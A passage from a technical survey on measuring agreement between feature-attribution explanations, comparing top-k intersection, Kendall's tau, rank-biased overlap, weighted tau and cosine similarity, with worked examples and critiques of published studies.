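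The dynamic *k* averaged 4.5 for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators marked an average of 4 words. Compared with a fixed *k* of 1, the dynamic *k* raised agreement@k by .10 for gradient × input (each gradient multiplied by the word's embedding) and by .01 for integrated gradients. Compared with a fixed *k* of 4, it raised agreement by .02 and .01 respectively, and it brought no improvement over fixed values above 5.

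Chance could account for part of these gains, because Agreement@k doesn't correct for it and the dynamic *k* for integrated gradients is on average larger than any of the fixed values it beat. The results show that a very small *k* understates agreement for these two methods, but they are weak evidence that peaks are better than a somewhat larger fixed *k*.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, base *k* on sampling noise instead. They run a method 50 times on the same input to estimate how each feature's score varies, then set *k* to the largest number of top-ranked features whose score distributions are clearly separate from each other. On four datasets of tables, not text, with a random forest, SHAP's *k* was at least as large as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs. This approach helps avoid comparing words whose order would change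 in the next run. It gives no useful cut-off for a method that returns the same scores every time, because then even tiny differences between features count as clear.

Researchers can also report the overlap for every *k*, or combine the values into one number, as rank-biased overlap does.

### Reading an overlap curve

Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, report such a curve. PLEX is a small neural network that learns to predict LIME or SHAP scores, so that users can explain new texts without the many altered copies that LIME and SHAP need. On a task with six emotions, PLEX and LIME gave the same top word nearly 80% of the time. The overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and to around 50% for the top three, then rose steadily. Rahulamathavan and colleagues interpret the rise as growing agreement on the broader set of important features.

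Chance alone would also make the overlap rise with *k*. The texts in this task average 22 words, so the chance level is about .05 for *k* = 1 and .14 for *k* = 3. The corrected scores are .79 and .42, so the initial fall is real and slightly larger after correction. If the corrected score then stayed at .42 for every larger *k*, the raw overlap would still rise to .55 for *k* = 5, .68 for *k* = 10 and 1 for *k* = 22. The raw overlap would be evidence of growing consensus only if it rose above these values.

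Even these values are probably too low, because they are based on the average text length, and short texts have a higher chance level. For *k* = 10, a ten-word text gives an overlap of 1 whatever the two rankings are. Since the network was trained on LIME's scores, a high overlap mainly shows that it reproduces LIME well.

### Ties at the cutoff

The top *k* is ambiguous when words on either side of the cutoff have the same score. In the shortened scores from the discussion of tau, each method keeps its three largest scores, and the other five words have scores of zero. For *k* = 5, each set must therefore include two of the five tied words.

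*The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) compares several ways to deal with this. One is to include the whole tied group and divide the number of shared words by the average size of the two sets. In the example, both sets then contain all eight words, so the overlap is 1 even though the attribution methods scored different words.

Another way is to average the overlap over every possible order of the tied words. If a tied group occupies ranks *t* to *b* and the cutoff falls inside it, each of its words is in the top *k* with probability

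$$\frac{k-t+1}{b-t+1}$$

In this example, this is 2/5, or .40. "Brilliant" and "dull" count fully. "Rescued" and "truly" each have a non-zero score in one list and a zero in the other, so they count .40 each. The remaining four words are tied in both lists and count .40 × .40 = .16 each. The total is 3.44, and dividing by 5 gives .69, barely above the chance level of .63.

Breaking ties by the same arbitrary rule in both lists tends to inflate the overlap. Corsi and Urbano found this effect in search engine rankings that break ties by document number. If software breaks the ties in the example by word position, "a" and "script" enter both sets and the overlap rises to .80.

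*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives tied words their average rank when training models whose explanations agree. This does not solve the problem. The five zeros all get rank 6, so the top five contains only three words and the top six contains all eight. It is simpler to keep *k* no larger than the number of words that both methods scored, which here means *k* = 3 and an overlap of .67.

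*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* groups nearly equal scores as ties, using a threshold of 1% of the range between a method's highest and lowest scores. This threshold scales with each method's scores, but a single extreme score can raise it and create extra ties.

### Stricter versions

Top-k intersection doesn't depend on the order of the words within the top *k*, or on their signs. Of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 18 also considered the order and 19 the signs. Krishna and colleagues therefore define three stricter measures that count a shared word only if it meets a further condition. All three select the top words by absolute value and divide the count by *k*.

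| Measure | Further condition for a shared word | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | none | .67 | 1 |
| Sign agreement | same sign in both | .67 | 1 |
| Rank agreement | same rank in both | .33 | .25 |
| Signed rank agreement | same sign and same rank | .33 | .25 |

For *k* = 3, the shared words are "brilliant" and "dull". Both have the same sign in A and B, so sign agreement equals feature agreement. If "dull" had a score of +.35 in B, feature agreement would still be .67 but sign agreement would fall to .33. Only "brilliant" has the same rank in both lists, because "dull" is third in A and second in B.

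Rank agreement can be very low for rankings that are nearly the same. For *k* = 4, the sets are identical, and the only change in order is that "rescued" moves from second place to fourth. This shifts "dull" and "truly" up by one place each, so three of the four words no longer match. If the last word of a ranking moved to the front, rank agreement would be 0 even though the other words kept their order.

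The chance level of rank agreement is 1/*n* for any *k*, because two random rankings have a probability of 1/*n* of holding the same word in a given place. On COMPAS, the chance level is .14 for rank agreement and .71 for feature agreement with *k* = 5, so raw scores on the two measures are not directly comparable, even within the same study.

*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* uses a measure that gives partial credit when an item's two ranks are close but not equal. It adds up how many places each item moves between the two top-k lists, divides by the largest possible total, and subtracts the result from 1. If every word outside the top *k* gets rank *k* + 1, the measure for the example is .67 at *k* = 3 and .80 at *k* = 4, where rank agreement is only .25.

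## When the two measures give opposite verdicts

A long text has a few important words and many unimportant ones, so Kendall's tau and top-k intersection can give opposite results for the same two rankings. Two constructed cases with 100 words each illustrate this.

In the same-top case, both rankings start with the same five words in the same order, and the other 95 words are in random order. The top-5 intersection is 1. Of the 4,950 pairs of words, 10 are within the top five and 5 × 95 = 475 combine a top-five word with one of the others, and all 485 of these are concordant. The remaining 4,465 pairs are as likely to be discordant as concordant, so they cancel out on average, and the expected tau is 485/4,950 ≈ .10.

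In the swapped-blocks case, the words at ranks 1 to 5 in one ranking are at ranks 6 to 10 in the other, and vice versa. The order within each block is the same, and every other word keeps its rank. The top fives have no word in common, so top-5 intersection is 0. Of the 4,950 pairs, only the 5 × 5 = 25 with one word from each block are discordant, so tau is (4,925 − 25)/4,950 = .99.

Tau depends mainly on low-ranked words because they make up most of the pairs. With 100 words, 90% of pairs contain no top-five word. Top-5 intersection ignores these pairs and the order within the top five. A significance test for tau can also fail to detect agreement at the top. Two rankings of 100 words can share the same top five and have a tau of only .10, which is below the 5% cutoff of about .13, even though unrelated rankings would share the same top five only once in 75 million times.

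The two measures conflict more as the text gets longer. With 10 words, the same-top case has an expected tau of .78 and the swapped-blocks case a tau of -.11, so tau and top-5 intersection broadly agree. With 20 words the values are .45 and .74, so tau is higher for the swapped blocks. Two methods that agreed only on the top five words of a 179-word film review would have an expected tau of about .06. Jain and Wallace found a much higher average of .37 for attention and gradients, so the two must have agreed on many less important words too.

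Which measure is more relevant depends on how the ranking is used. If an application highlights the five most important words, the two rankings produce the same highlights in the same-top case and completely different ones in the swapped-blocks case. If an analyst instead deletes the 50 least important words, the two rankings lead to the same deletions in the swapped-blocks case, but only about 53% of the deleted words are the same in the same-top case.

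### Evidence from loan and vehicle data

Two studies from 2026 report this kind of conflict, both on non-text data. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained an ensemble of five models to predict defaults from 17 features, using a dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They ranked the features by SHAP over 100 applications and by LIME over 50. The two top-10 lists share eight features, an overlap of .80, but tau on those eight is only .43 (p = .18).

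Pratama and Tseng conclude that SHAP and LIME agree on which features matter but not on their order. The evidence for both claims is limited. The two top tens share eight features, but two random top tens from 17 features would share 5.9 on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time. A tau of .43 means that the methods order 20 of the 28 pairs alike. With eight items, tau must be at least .64 to be significant, so this result doesn't establish whether the orders are related. The calculation also excludes any feature that appears in only one top ten, including LIME's highest-ranked feature, which SHAP ranks eleventh. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of applications, since SHAP and LIME explained different numbers of them.

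In the same study, Pratama and Tseng also used SHAP to rank the features separately for each of the five models in the ensemble. Between pairs of models, the top-ten overlap averaged .86 and tau averaged .78. The overlap is only .06 higher than between SHAP and LIME, while tau is .35 higher. An analyst who reported only the top-ten overlap would have missed most of the difference between the two comparisons.

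The order mattered because the system averaged the SHAP and LIME scores and gave the top four features to a language model, which wrote an explanation of the decision. When two methods agree on a set but not on its order, which features make the top four can depend on how the analyst rescales the scores. Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the two sets of features instead of averaging the scores.

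The vehicle study, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio*, appears to report a larger gap. It uses simulated data from 20 car sensors to test whether one attribution method gives the same ranking when its input data change slightly. Across 100 random resamples, the top-8 overlap was 1.00 and tau within the top eight was .98, but tau over all 20 sensors was .22. The paper attributes the low value to changes in the middle and lower ranks.

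However, these three values can't all describe the same pairs of rankings. If both rankings have the same top eight sensors, all 96 pairs of a top-eight sensor and a lower one are concordant. A tau of .98 within the top eight adds about 27 to the difference between concordant and discordant pairs. Even if the order of the other 12 sensors were reversed, tau would be (96 + 27 − 66)/190 = .30, and if their order were random, it would average .65. Either the values come from different comparisons or one of them is wrong, so the study is weak evidence for a gap of this size.

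*MCIR* reports a smaller and more plausible gap. When its attribution method used fewer observations but the predictive model stayed the same, tau-b was .72 to .89 for the top of the ranking and .55 to .76 for the complete ranking. Low ranks are probably less stable because their scores are often close to zero, so small changes can reorder them.

### Average overlap

One way to give more weight to the top without relying on a single cutoff is to compute top-k intersection at every depth from 1 to *k* and take the mean. This is average overlap:

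$$AO_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k} O_d$$

In the running example, the overlaps for the absolute order are 1, .50, .67, 1, 1, .83, .86 and 1, so the average overlap over all eight words is .86. "Brilliant", which is first in both rankings, counts at all eight depths and accounts for 34% of the highest possible score, while a word ranked last in both counts only at depth 8 and accounts for less than 2%.

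An average overlap of .86 shows less agreement than it seems to. The overlap at full depth is always 1, because both lists then contain every word. Unrelated rankings of eight words average .56, and even a ranking and its reverse score .37.

Which of the 100-word cases scores higher can also depend on the maximum depth. Down to depth 10, average overlap is .83 for the same-top case and .35 for the swapped-blocks case. Over all 100 words, the same-top case falls to .63 and the swapped-blocks case rises to .94. The swapped-blocks case rises because its rankings overlap completely at every depth from 10 to 100, and those 91 depths outweigh the first nine.

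### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also averages the overlaps, but gives each depth less weight than the one before. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and share only some items. The formula is

$$RBO = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1} O_d$$

where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. For two complete rankings of the same *n* words, the overlap is 1 at depth *n*, and the usual extrapolated version keeps it at 1 for all greater depths.

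Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) explain *p* in *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* by imagining a person who compares two lists from the top down. The person compares the top words, then the top two, then the top three, and after each step stops with probability 1 − *p*. RBO is roughly the expected overlap at the depth where the person stops. This depth is 10 on average with *p* = .9 and about 3 with *p* = .68, so a smaller *p* puts more weight on the first few words.

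The share of the total weight that belongs to the first *d* ranks is

$$W_d = 1-p^{d-1}+\frac{1-p}{p}\,d\left(\ln\frac{1}{1-p}-\sum_{i=1}^{d-1}\frac{p^i}{i}\right)$$

For *p* = .68 and *d* = 3, this gives 86%. The person stops within the first three depths only 69% of the time, but the top three words also count towards the overlap at greater depths.

For the running example in absolute order, RBO is .83 with *p* = .68 and .91 with *p* = .9. The higher value does not mean that the rankings agree better by that standard, because the chance level rises too. Adding up the weighted chance levels *d*/*n* gives, for two unrelated complete rankings of *n* words, an average RBO of

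$$\frac{1-p^n}{n(1-p)}$$

For eight words, this is .37 when *p* = .68 and .71 when *p* = .9. With the same correction for chance as for top-k intersection, the two scores become .73 and .69.

### Weighted tau

Vigna's weighted tau, published in 2015, compares pairs of words as Kendall's tau does, but gives more weight to pairs near the top. In its most common form, a pair at ranks *r* and *s* has a weight of 1/*r* + 1/*s*. The pair at ranks 1 and 2 has a weight of 1.5, and the pair at ranks 99 and 100 has a weight of about 0.02. Weighted tau is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs.

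A pair's weight usually differs between the two rankings, so SciPy's version computes the measure once with each set of ranks and averages the results. In the running example, the two values are .77 and .80, which average to .79, compared with .71 for ordinary tau. The weighted version is higher because two of the four discordant pairs, "script" with "by" and "a", are near the bottom and get little weight.

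The table shows all the measures for the two 100-word cases. The values for the same-top case are averages over all random orders of the other 95 words.

| Measure | Same-top case | Swapped-blocks case | Unrelated rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 intersection | 1 | 0 | .05 |
| Kendall's tau | .10 | .99 | 0 |
| Weighted tau | .47 | .94 | 0 |
| Average overlap, depth 10 | .83 | .35 | .06 |
| Average overlap, depth 100 | .63 | .94 | .51 |
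| RBO, *p* = .68 | .95 | .09 | .03 |
| RBO, *p* = .9 | .72 | .51 | .10 |
| RBO, *p* = .99 | .75 | .94 | .63 |

Weighted tau, like ordinary tau, is higher for the swapped blocks. Weighting raises the same-top score from .10 to .47 but lowers the swapped-blocks score only from .99 to .94. The weights 1/*r* fall slowly, and there are so many low-ranked pairs that pairs without a top-five word still have 53% of the total weight. Weights that fell faster would change the result, but the analyst would have to choose the rate.

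A high weighted tau therefore does not prove that two rankings share the same top items. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) uses the measure to compare a general language model with a version trained further on medical text. Keng and Sun rank internal components, not words, by how accurately each one answers questions about medical jargon on its own. Weighted tau was .72 (95% CI .69 to .76) for choosing a term's definition and .59 (95% CI .47 to .65) for recognising whether a term is jargon. They interpret the .72 as close agreement at the top. Their list of top components is better evidence for this, since the same four come first in both models, though in a different order.

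RBO is higher for the same-top case when *p* is below about .93, and higher for the swapped blocks when *p* is larger. At *p* = .99, the same-top case scores .75, which is not far above the chance level of .63, even though the five most important words match perfectly.

### Requirements for a similarity measure

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) sets out four requirements for a measure that compares two LIME explanations. The researchers needed the measure to guide a search for small rewordings that change an explanation as much as possible. It should give more weight to higher ranks, so that moving a word from 1st to 10th place matters more than moving one from 10th to 20th. It should also take account of the size of the scores, and work for lists with different words and lists of different lengths.

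The last two requirements become necessary when a text is reworded. Suppose scores B come from a version of the running example that has "saved" in place of "rescued", and the analyst treats these as different words. Tau cannot compare lists with different items, so the analyst might drop both words and compute tau on the other seven. Only two of the 21 remaining pairs are discordant, and tau rises from .71 to .81. The explanations seem more alike because the calculation leaves out the word that moved most within the top half of the ranking. RBO with *p* = .68 falls from .83 to .77, because "rescued" and "saved" each appear in only one list.

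The table applies the four requirements to the measures in their standard forms.

| Requirement | Kendall's tau | Top-k intersection | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ranks count more | no | only through the cutoff | yes |
| Score sizes count | no | no | no |
| Works with different words | no | yes | yes |
| Works with different lengths | no | yes, if both lists have at least *k* words | yes |

Burger and colleagues say RBO is the only measure they considered that meets all four requirements. But RBO uses only ranks, so doubling the top word's score doesn't change it. Its weights come from *p*, not from LIME's scores. In their appendix, Burger and colleagues describe position as "a coarse form of weighting", so RBO meets the second requirement only loosely.

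They also list tau as meeting the first requirement, but an example in the same appendix contradicts this. When two neighbouring items swap places in a list of 26, tau is .99 whether they are the first two or the last two. RBO with *p* = .9 is .90 for the swap at the top and over .999 for the swap at the bottom.

Top-k intersection partly meets the first requirement. With *k* = 5, moving a word from 1st to 10th place lowers the score by .20, and moving one from 10th to 20th has no effect, as Burger and colleagues would want. But moving a word from 1st to 5th place also has no effect, and moving one from 5th to 6th lowers the score as much as moving one from 1st to 100th.

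Burger and colleagues also compared the measures on 50,000 random shufflings of a 50-item list. RBO changed smoothly, whereas the other measures, which they applied to the top five, were 0 for more than half of the shufflings. This is as expected, because two unrelated rankings of 50 items share no top-five items 58% of the time. Smooth changes help an automatic search detect small improvements. But for someone who only wants to know whether two explanations agree, a small positive RBO between shuffled lists is no more informative than a 0.

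### The cost of choosing a weighting

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) requires choosing *p* instead of *k*, and published values of *p* differ greatly. Burger and colleagues used .75 for film reviews averaging 230 tokens, .49 for descriptions of symptoms averaging 29, and .32 for a dataset about gender bias with texts averaging 11. They chose these values so that roughly 90% to 95% of the weight fell on the top five, three and two words respectively. Jørgensen and colleagues used .68 because the people in their study ranked about three words per sentence on average. PyTerrier, a software library for search experiments, uses a default of .99.

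The top word has 82% of the weight when *p* = .32 but only 5% when *p* = .99, where the first ten words together have 27%. Using the library's default for word attributions therefore gives a measure that depends mostly on words few readers would look at. For a text of 100 words, this measure also scores the swapped blocks higher than the matching top five.

Burger and colleagues adjusted *p* to the length of the text, which makes sense because five words are a much larger share of a short explanation than of a long one. But RBO then measures something different in each dataset. If RBO is lower for film reviews than for symptom descriptions, the cause may be less agreement, a different *p* or a different chance level.

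Raw values are hard to interpret for the same reason. Jørgensen and colleagues compared the words people ranked highest with those ranked highest by SHAP or LIME. They found an average RBO of .50 across all their models and languages, and called this fair agreement. RBO with *p* = .68 would be .18 for two unrelated complete rankings of 17 words, which is about the average sentence length in their data. This baseline is only approximate because the human rankings were incomplete, but it suggests the agreement was well above chance.

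It is best to choose *p* before computing results, based on how many words the intended readers will see. If an interface shows three words, .68 is a reasonable choice because it puts about 86% of the weight on those three, and .9 does the same for ten words. When two comparisons are close, the analyst can also compute RBO for a few other values of *p* to see whether their order changes.

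## What a comparison of ranks leaves out

Tau, top-k intersection and rank-biased overlap (RBO) weight ranks differently, but all start from an ordered list of words. That list does not show how large the scores were, which words are synonyms or neighbours, or whether the classifier could have used one word as easily as another. Two explanations can therefore look more or less alike than they are.

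### The size of the scores

Suppose the two highest scores in an eight-word text are .301 and .300, and a second explanation swaps them. One of the 28 pairs is discordant, so tau is .93. If the two highest scores are .60 and .01, with six smaller ones below them, the same swap also gives a tau of .93. The change is negligible in the first case, but in the second nearly all of the effect moves from one word to another. Top-k intersection is also the same in both cases, at 0 for *k* = 1 and 1 for every larger *k*.

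A ranking can also hide a difference completely. The scores .90, .02 and .01 are in the same order as .34, .33 and .32, so every rank measure gives 1. But one word has almost all the credit in the first explanation, and three words share it almost equally in the second.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found that the top features often differ even when the scores change only slightly. They ran SHAP five times on the same trained model and inputs, using tabular data rather than text. SHAP fills in the features it treats as absent with values from a sample of background rows, and each run drew a different sample of 100 rows. For every input, the researchers compared all ten pairs of runs by the Euclidean distance between the scores (the square root of the sum of squared differences) and by the Jaccard distance between the sets of top three features.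 They counted how often each distance exceeded a threshold from a random simulation.

The Euclidean distance exceeded its threshold in 0% of comparisons, after rounding, on all four datasets. For one type of neural network, the top-three distance exceeded its threshold in 24% of comparisons on income data, 28% and 30% on two small datasets on credit and diabetes, and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers. On the two small datasets, the usual leading feature stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs, so most changes were lower in the ranking. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed in 43% of comparisons.

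Hwang and colleagues suggest that the contrast arises because the scores are close, so a small change is enough to reorder the features. Their evidence is indirect, because they report average scores per feature and not the gaps within individual explanations. The 0% and the 49% are also not on the same scale, because the two thresholds come from different simulations and the one for Euclidean distance depends on a total score of .4 that the researchers chose.

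Replacing the random background rows with cluster averages made repeated runs much more alike, but the same contrast appeared. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distances between these explanations and ones that used all of the training data as background were still below the threshold, but the top-three distance exceeded its threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Confident predictions were not reliably more stable, since several types of model had larger distances between runs for them than for uncertain predictions on this dataset.

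Features with close scores can swap ranks between runs, and whether this matters depends on how the explanation is used. A lender who gives a rejected applicant the top three reasons would give different reasons if a swap changed the top three. An analyst who wants to know roughly how much each feature contributed would get nearly the same answer from either run.

### Cosine similarity and tau

One way to take account of score size is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of scores:

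$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Multiplying every score in a list by ten doesn't change the cosine similarity, but changing one score relative to the others does. For the absolute scores A and B of the running example, the cosine is .96, while tau is .71. The cosine is high mainly because "brilliant" has by far the largest score in both lists and contributes 63% of the sum in the numerator. When no score is negative, the cosine expected by chance is also above 0. If scores B were shuffled at random among the eight words, the cosine would average .50.

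*Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (Wang and Kong, 2022) proves a link between cosine similarity and tau. Wang and Kong wanted to train image classifiers whose attributions stay the same after imperceptible changes to an image. Researchers usually measure success with tau, but tau changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Earlier work had used distances between scores instead. Wang and Kong show an image with three altered copies. The attributions for all three copies are the same L1 distance (.7) from the original's, but their taus are very different, and the cosine follows the changes in tau.

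Their theorem compares two lists of non-negative scores, *X* and *X*′, with a random list *Y* of positive scores. It assumes that one can turn *X* into *X*′ by a series of steps, each of which either swaps two entries or shrinks one entry, and that the cosine with *Y* never rises along the way. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)]$$

where the average is over all lists *Y* that meet the condition. The swaps are easy to follow. Swapping two entries lowers the cosine only if the two words were a concordant pair, and in that case it lowers tau too. Shrinking an entry is less clear-cut, because it can lower the cosine without changing the order at all.

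The theorem is about averages, so an analyst cannot use it to infer tau from the cosine for a particular text. The lists (.60, .03, .02, .01) and (.60, .01, .02, .03) have a cosine of .999 and a tau of 0. For the lists (.90, .02, .01) and (.34, .33, .32), the cosine is only .61 although tau is 1. The theorem also assumes non-negative scores, so it applies to absolute scores and attention weights but not to signed scores.

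Ignoring size is an advantage when the two methods' scores have no common scale. For example, if the inputs to a softmax double, each attention weight becomes proportional to its own square. Large weights grow and small ones shrink, but their order stays the same, so tau does not change. This suits an analyst who only wants to know whether attention and SHAP pick out the same words. Rank measures also prevent a single extreme score from determining the whole result, as "brilliant" nearly does for the cosine above.

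When the same method is compared across repeated runs or retrained models, the scores share a scale, and reporting a distance or cosine similarity alongside tau takes almost no extra work. A low tau with a cosine near 1 suggests that the words that change places have small or nearly equal scores.

### Synonyms

Rank measures match words by their spelling, which causes trouble when researchers reword a text to test whether its explanation is stable. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gives the example of a patient's message about feeling "really sick" and having a rash. The reworded message has "real sickly" instead, and "alarmed" in place of "worried". LIME's top seven words are:

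| Rank | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rash | body |
| 2 | body | rash |
| 3 | worried | alarmed |
| 4 | really | feeling |
| 5 | sick | sickly |
| 6 | feeling | over |
| 7 | over | real |

A person would probably call these explanations similar, but the lists share only four of their ten distinct words, so the Jaccard index is .40. To correct for this, Burger gives partial credit for each replaced word according to its similarity to its replacement, measured by the cosine between the two words' embeddings. Identical words have a similarity of 1.

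| Measure | Standard | Synonym-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | .40 | .64 |
| "Kendall" | 0 | .23 |
| Spearman's footrule | .35 | .59 |
| RBO, *p* = .7 | .48 | .89 |
| RBO, *p* = .9 | .54 | .85 |

Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word moves. A weighted Jaccard index of .64 implies that the three replaced words have an average similarity of about .8 to their replacements, since (4 + 3 × .8)/10 = .64. Perfect synonyms would give .70, because the denominator would still count each pair, such as "sick" and "sickly", as two words. Burger describes another version that counts each pair once, which would give 6.4/7 = .91.

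The measure that Burger calls Kendall's tau counts the ranks at which the two lists have different words, so it is closer to Krishna and colleagues' rank agreement. It is 0 here because no word keeps its exact place. If we treat each replacement as the word it replaced and compute the usual tau, 16 of the 21 pairs are concordant and tau is .52. Burger concludes that Kendall's tau is poorly suited to this kind of test, but the evidence covers only the version that compares places.

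The weighted RBO for *p* = .7 also looks too high. The top words are "rash" and "body", and neither is a replacement for the other, so the overlap at depth 1 should be 0. RBO then cannot exceed *p*, but the reported value is .89, probably because the calculation also gave credit for words that merely have similar embeddings.

Burger applied the weighting to rewordings that an automatic search found for two datasets. A rewording counts as a successful attack if the similarity of the explanations falls below a threshold. Averaged over four thresholds, the weighting lowered the success rate for the Jaccard index from 54% to 1% on short tweets and from 64% to 8% on symptom descriptions. For RBO with *p* = .7, the rate fell much less, from 19% to 13% on the tweets and from 14% to 11% on the symptom descriptions.

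These results suggest that some reported instability comes from matching words by spelling. The size of the effect is less certain, because the search tried to lower the unweighted measures, and a search that tried to lower the weighted ones might succeed more often. The effect also depends on where the similarity values come from. When Burger used a thesaurus that treats two words as either synonyms or not, the success rate for the Jaccard index was 34% on tweets and 28% on symptoms. Embeddings can overstate similarity, since they often give some similarity to words that are not synonyms.

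### Neighbouring words

Two explanations can also pick different words from the same part of a text. The same problem arises with images, where an attribution may move by one pixel and lose its whole overlap. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2024, count a top pixel as a match if it lies close to a top pixel in the other attribution. If *S*ₖ and *T*ₖ are the two sets of top pixels and *N*_w(*S*ₖ) is the set of all pixels within *w* steps of *S*ₖ in either direction, the measure is

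$$\frac{|N_w(S_k)\cap T_k|}{k}$$

or the same with *S*ₖ and *T*ₖ exchanged. With *w* = 0, it is ordinary top-k intersection. For one picture of a flower and *k* = 1,000, top-k intersection was .14 after an attack on the attribution. Allowing a distance of one pixel raised it to .25 or .37, depending on the direction, and two pixels raised it to .40 or .62. For tau, Kamath and colleagues first replace each pixel's score with the average over its neighbourhood and then rank the pixels as usual.

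They also asked people to compare attributions of original and altered images, and report that 70% of answers agreed with the locality-aware measure and 30% with top-k intersection. This is weak support for the locality-aware measure because an answer counted for it if the person thought the two attributions were the same, preferred the altered one, or found them different but both related to the image. Only a preference for the original attribution counted for top-k intersection.

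We can adapt the measure to text by counting words instead of pixels, but a text has far fewer words than an image has pixels. In the running example with *k* = 3, the top words are "brilliant", "rescued" and "dull" in A, and "brilliant", "dull" and "truly" in B. "Truly" is next to "brilliant", so with *w* = 1 the score rises from .67 to 1. But every word in the phrase is within one place of a top word in A, so any three words would score 1. If we instead check A's top words against B's, the score stays at .67, because "rescued" is not next to any of B's top words. In a 20-word text, the neighbourhoods of four top words can cover up to 12 words, which can raise the chance level from .20 to .60.

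Distance is also a crude guide to which words belong together. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) use grammar instead. They divide each sentence into short phrases, such as "the ships" or "are unloading", and count a phrase as selected if it contains at least one top word. They applied this to the same six attribution methods and inference task as in their earlier study of dynamic *k*.

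Matching single words can be too strict. In one study, two gradient methods both selected the same 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, gradient × input picked the determiner. Each method usually chose only one of the two words, so top-k intersection counts many of these cases as disagreement, although both methods point to the same phrase.

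Kamp and colleagues report average agreement of .61 for words and .69 for phrases, on a scale from .50 (no overlap) to 1. Most of the increase seems to arise because phrases are easier to match by chance. When each method's scores are shuffled and the top words are selected with the dynamic *k*, agreement still averages .58 for words and .66 for phrases, so the reported values exceed chance by about .03 in both cases. Kamp and colleagues instead compare their values with random baselines of .54 and .57, which would mean that phrases improve agreement beyond chance. Those baselines assume four top words per text, but the agreement values come from the dynamic *k*, which often selects more.

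Whether a phrase is the right unit also depends on the task. Kamp and colleagues warn that the choice between a noun and its modifier can matter much more in other tasks. In sentiment analysis, a phrase-level comparison would match an explanation that highlights "acting" in "truly brilliant acting" with one that highlights "brilliant", although only "brilliant" expresses a judgment of the acting.

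### Words that carry the same information

Two words can be interchangeable for the classifier even if they are not synonyms or neighbours. Suppose that "superb" and "excellent" nearly always occur together in the training reviews. A model can then rely on either word and make the same predictions. If one training run produces a model that ranks "superb" first and "excellent" last among eight words, and another run produces the reverse, with the other six words in the same order, tau is only .07. The two models do rely on different words, but the difference comes from an arbitrary choice during training.

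*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint of May 2026 by three independent researchers, proves that no ranking method can avoid this problem entirely. The theorem concerns three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features.

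The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and some other model scores the second higher. The preprint calls this the Rashomon property. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say "superb", and if the ranking is also stable, it puts "superb" first for every model. But some model gives "excellent" the higher score, and the ranking is not faithful to that model. So no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

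The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but this doesn't establish that the premise holds for a given classifier. They argue that the premise holds when the two features are symmetric in the data and the type of model has no built-in bias toward either. Swapping the features' roles in a good model then produces an equally good model with the opposite order. Under this symmetry, any fixed order also contradicts half of the models. But exact symmetry is unlikely for words, because one is usually a little more informative than the other and a pretrained language model already represents them differently.

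The definition of stability is also very strict, since a single model with the opposite order violates it. So the theorem can't be used to predict how low tau will be between two trainings. It is stated for global importance, such as a feature's average absolute SHAP score over a whole dataset, but the proof also works for the words of one text, as long as two models rank a pair of them in opposite orders.

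### What averaging over models achieves

The preprint's answer is DASH, which averages the scores over *M* models trained with different random seeds. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from model to model. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a single model reverses the average order with probability Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the average of *M* models, the probability is

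$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}\right)$$

If Δ is half of σ, a single model reverses the order 31% of the time, and an average of 25 models does so 0.6% of the time. Reducing the probability to 5% takes about 2.71 σ²/Δ² models, which is 11 when Δ is half of σ and 120 when Δ is 0.15 of σ.

If two features are exactly interchangeable, Δ is 0 and using more models cannot determine their order. Their averages will still differ slightly by chance, so sorting by average would again produce an arbitrary ranking. The preprint recommends treating two features as tied unless their average gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An analyst can then compare the rankings with tau-b, which allows for ties.

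In a simulation with groups of correlated features, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. Another method, which ranks two features only when their confidence intervals don't overlap, had rates of 0.2–3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

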